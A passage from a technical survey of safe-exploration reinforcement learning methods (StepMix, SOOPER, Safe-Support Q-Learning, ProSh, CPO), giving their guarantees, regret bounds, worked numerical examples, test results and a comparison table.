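Suppose the floor is 45, the safe candidate's pessimistic estimate is 47 and the bolder one's is 37. Then ρ is 2/10 = 0.2, which makes the mixture's estimate exactly 45. If more data raise the bolder candidate's estimate to 43, ρ rises to 0.5.

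Like α in conservative policy iteration, the weight ρ limits how often the agent takes the less certain option. But ρ depends on how much harm is still possible given the data. Once the data show that the optimistic policy is safe, the agent can adopt it completely, however much it differs from the baseline.

Let H be the length of an episode, K the number of episodes, and S and A the numbers of states and actions. Let z be the slack between the baseline's expected reward and the floor, and Δ₀ the gap between the best policy and the baseline. Apart from constants and logarithms, the regret is at most

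√(H³SAK) + H³S²A + H³SAΔ₀(1/z² + S/z)

With high probability, every episode also meets the constraint. Only the first term grows with the number of episodes, and no algorithm can improve on its rate even without a constraint, so caution adds only a fixed amount to the bound. DOPE and OptPess-LP, two earlier methods that also limit every episode, have bounds in which 1/z multiplies the growing term.

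The bound's fixed last term can still be large. With ten states, four actions, ten steps per episode, a gap of 1 and a slack of 0.5, it is 960,000. If we ignore the hidden factors, the bound improves on keeping the baseline only after about 1.6 million episodes.

Li and colleagues describe the added regret from caution as matching a known lower bound up to a constant. This holds as the number of episodes grows, but even the 1/z² part of that regret exceeds the lower bound by a factor of 1 + Δ₀/z, which grows as the slack shrinks.

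In their tests on random problems with at most five states and three steps, StepMix never violated the constraint and converged to the best policy. An unconstrained method violated it in early episodes. DOPE began exploring sooner than StepMix but had much higher regret, and OptPess-LP never departed from the baseline policy.

Li and colleagues justify limiting every episode with the example of a robot that must not damage itself while learning to walk. But the minimum they set on expected reward, like a limit on average cost, still allows an occasional fall.

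### A prior policy that takes over

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, let the agent hand over control in the middle of an episode. Their method, SOOPER, starts with a cautious policy, called the prior, which they obtain from a simulator or from recorded data. At each step, the agent may take its own action only if

cost so far + γᵗ × pessimistic future cost < d_C

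The future cost is the cost the agent expects if it takes the action and then follows the prior policy. If the sum reaches the limit, the agent takes the prior policy's action instead.

Suppose the limit is 5 and costs are undiscounted. If the robot has incurred a cost of 2 and the pessimistic estimate of a long stride's future cost is 2.5, it may take the stride. If it has incurred 3 and the estimate is 2.2, it must follow the prior policy instead.

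The agent makes the estimate pessimistic by adding a penalty wherever its learned model of the environment is uncertain. With high probability, the expected cost of every episode's policy then stays within the limit. This guarantee requires a prior that is safe under every model consistent with the initial knowledge, an environment that changes smoothly with known constants, and accurate estimates of the model's own uncertainty.

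The agent improves its policy in trials simulated with the learned model. A trial ends when the prior would take over, and the agent then receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward the prior would earn from there. It therefore learns to avoid handovers wherever it can do better safely. A bonus for uncertain states encourages it to collect data that will give it more choices.

Wendl and colleagues also bound the total regret over N episodes by a multiple of Γ^(7/2) × √N, where Γ measures how much there is to learn about the environment. This bound guarantees that the average regret per episode approaches zero only if Γ grows more slowly than the seventh root of N, which holds only for fairly smooth environments.

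SOOPER stayed within the cost limit throughout training on all five simulated tasks used to test it, even though the prior had learned under slightly wrong physics. It also matched or beat every other method that stayed within the limit throughout training on all five.

In another test, the prior had learned to reach large targets and the agent had to reach small ones. A method that fell back on a hand-written braking policy was also safe but learned more slowly. Two versions that trained a new policy from scratch did not learn the task within 200 episodes. A good prior therefore helps with learning as well as safety.

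The researchers then trained a real remote-controlled car to reach a goal behind three tyres. In five runs, SOOPER roughly doubled the prior's reward and kept the measured cost within the limit. The cost of a collision was the car's kinetic energy, so the limit allowed gentle contact. In a simulated version, the agent used the prior less as training went on.

### Learning only from safe behaviour

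Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026) set a stricter standard in *Safe-Support Q-Learning*: the agent should never visit an unsafe state during training. They collect all the data with a fixed behaviour policy, which they assume never leaves the safe states. This policy doesn't have to perform well, but it must vary its actions enough for the agent to learn. The policy being trained doesn't act until training is over, so its updates can't cause accidents before then.

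The agent learns the value Q of each action from the target

reward + γλ × ln Σₐ π_b(a|s′) exp(Q(s′, a)/λ)

where s′ is the next state, π_b is the behaviour policy and λ sets how closely the agent should follow it. If the robot's behaviour policy takes the long stride 20% of the time, and the two actions are worth 60 and 50, the logarithmic term without γ is 58.4 with λ = 1 and 53.0 with λ = 10. As λ grows, it approaches the behaviour policy's own average of 52. The final policy is π_b reweighted by exp(Q/λ), as with a language model's reference.

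Lim and colleagues prove that this target has a unique solution, but safety during training depends entirely on the assumption about the behaviour policy. They acknowledge that their practical version allows a small chance of unsafe states. A behaviour policy learned by imitating a dataset may choose actions outside the data, so when they use one, they train without any interaction.

The final policy has no safety guarantee either. To keep the formula well defined, the method gives every action a small probability, even actions the behaviour policy never takes. Suppose one of four actions is unsafe and untried, so its value is still its initial zero, while the three safe actions each have a value of −10. With 1% of the probability spread evenly over the four actions and λ = 1, the final policy would choose the unsafe action 98% of the time.

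The tests used two simple tasks, with five runs each. In FrozenLake, a grid of 16 squares with holes, the agent outperformed its behaviour policy and learned faster than ordinary Q-learning. In most versions of CartPole, the task of balancing a pole on a cart, it performed well and tilted the pole less than other methods with similar scores. When it had to imitate a dataset and choose from a continuous range of actions, it became too cautious and scored poorly.

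### Shielding the action probabilities

A shield is a filter that stops an agent from taking dangerous actions. Classic shields use a model of the environment and block such actions completely. *PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) introduces ProSh, a shield that needs no model and changes the probabilities of actions instead. CSC rejects individual actions whose predicted risk is above a cutoff.

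ProSh gives the agent a budget for future costs and updates it after every step. A critic estimates the lowest future cost that is still possible after each action. If the average over the agent's proposed actions exceeds the budget, the shield mixes in the safest action with weight

(proposed average − budget) / (proposed average − cost of the safest action)

Suppose the lowest possible future cost is 2 after a long stride and 0.5 after a short step, again without discounting. The robot proposes each with probability 0.5, so the average cost is 1.25, which exceeds its budget of 1. The weight is 0.25/0.75, or one third, which lowers the long-stride probability to one third and the average cost to 1. A shield that blocked every action with a cost above the budget would forbid the long stride, even though taking it a third of the time keeps the average cost within the budget.

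Let e be the critic's largest error over all states and actions. With a starting budget of d_C, the expected cost is at most

d_C + 2e/(1−γ)

The formula contains no δ, so it holds however much the policy changes between updates. As the critic's error vanishes, ProSh can also come close to the best policy that stays within the limit, but the proof covers only deterministic environments.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues argue that the accuracy of trust-region bounds depends heavily on the size of the region. CPO's bound supports this, because the excess cost it allows grows with √δ. They also argue that trust-region methods give no formal guarantee that an update is safe, even late in training. This is fair for the algorithms used in practice. The strict update that Achiam and colleagues began with does have a guarantee, but only with exact advantages and tiny steps.

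ProSh's guarantee depends on another quantity that the agent can't measure, the critic's error e. With γ = 0.99, keeping the excess cost below 1 requires e to be at most 0.005 in every state, on a scale where the total cost can reach 100. The critic is least accurate early in training, when the agent most needs protection.

The researchers compared ProSh with five other methods on six Safety Gymnasium tasks, with three runs each. ProSh stayed within the limit throughout on two running tasks and after a short initial period on two circling tasks. CPO broke the limit in most tasks, though it earned more reward than ProSh on the two hardest navigation tasks. PPO-Saute, which also tracks the remaining budget, was at least as safe as ProSh and earned the most reward on the hopper task, but almost none on those two navigation tasks.

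### Comparing the safeguards

The next table sets these methods beside the trust-region methods with a cost limit from earlier sections:

| Method | What must be known beforehand | What is guaranteed | When | What plays the role of step size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO, C-TRPO | A first policy within the cost limit | A ceiling on expected cost, usually too high to be useful | After each update, with exact advantages | The KL limit, δ |
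| KL penalty to a reference | A reference policy | The best policy is the reference reweighted by reward | Once training has found the optimum | The penalty weight, β (smaller is bolder) |
| CUCRL2 | A baseline, and that every policy reaches every state | Expected total reward within a set fraction of the baseline's | At every step, with high probability | The tolerance and the saved-up budget |
| StepMix | A baseline whose expected reward is above the floor | Expected reward above the floor | In every episode, with high probability | The mixture weight, ρ |
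| SOOPER | A safe prior and limits on how the environment can behave | Expected cost within the limit | In every episode, with high probability | The penalty for model uncertainty (smaller is bolder) |
| Safe-Support Q-Learning | A varied behaviour policy that stays in safe states | No unsafe states, by assumption | While collecting data, but not afterwards | None in training; λ for the final policy |
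| ProSh | No model, but the cost critic must become accurate | Expected cost within the limit plus 2e/(1−γ) | Throughout training, but loosely at first | The weight on the safest action (smaller is bolder) |

Only the trust-region methods have a guarantee that weakens directly as updates get larger. A large update can still weaken ProSh's protection by taking the agent into states where the critic has little data and makes large errors. StepMix and SOOPER handle this better because their estimates become more pessimistic where data are scarce, which returns control to the baseline or the prior.
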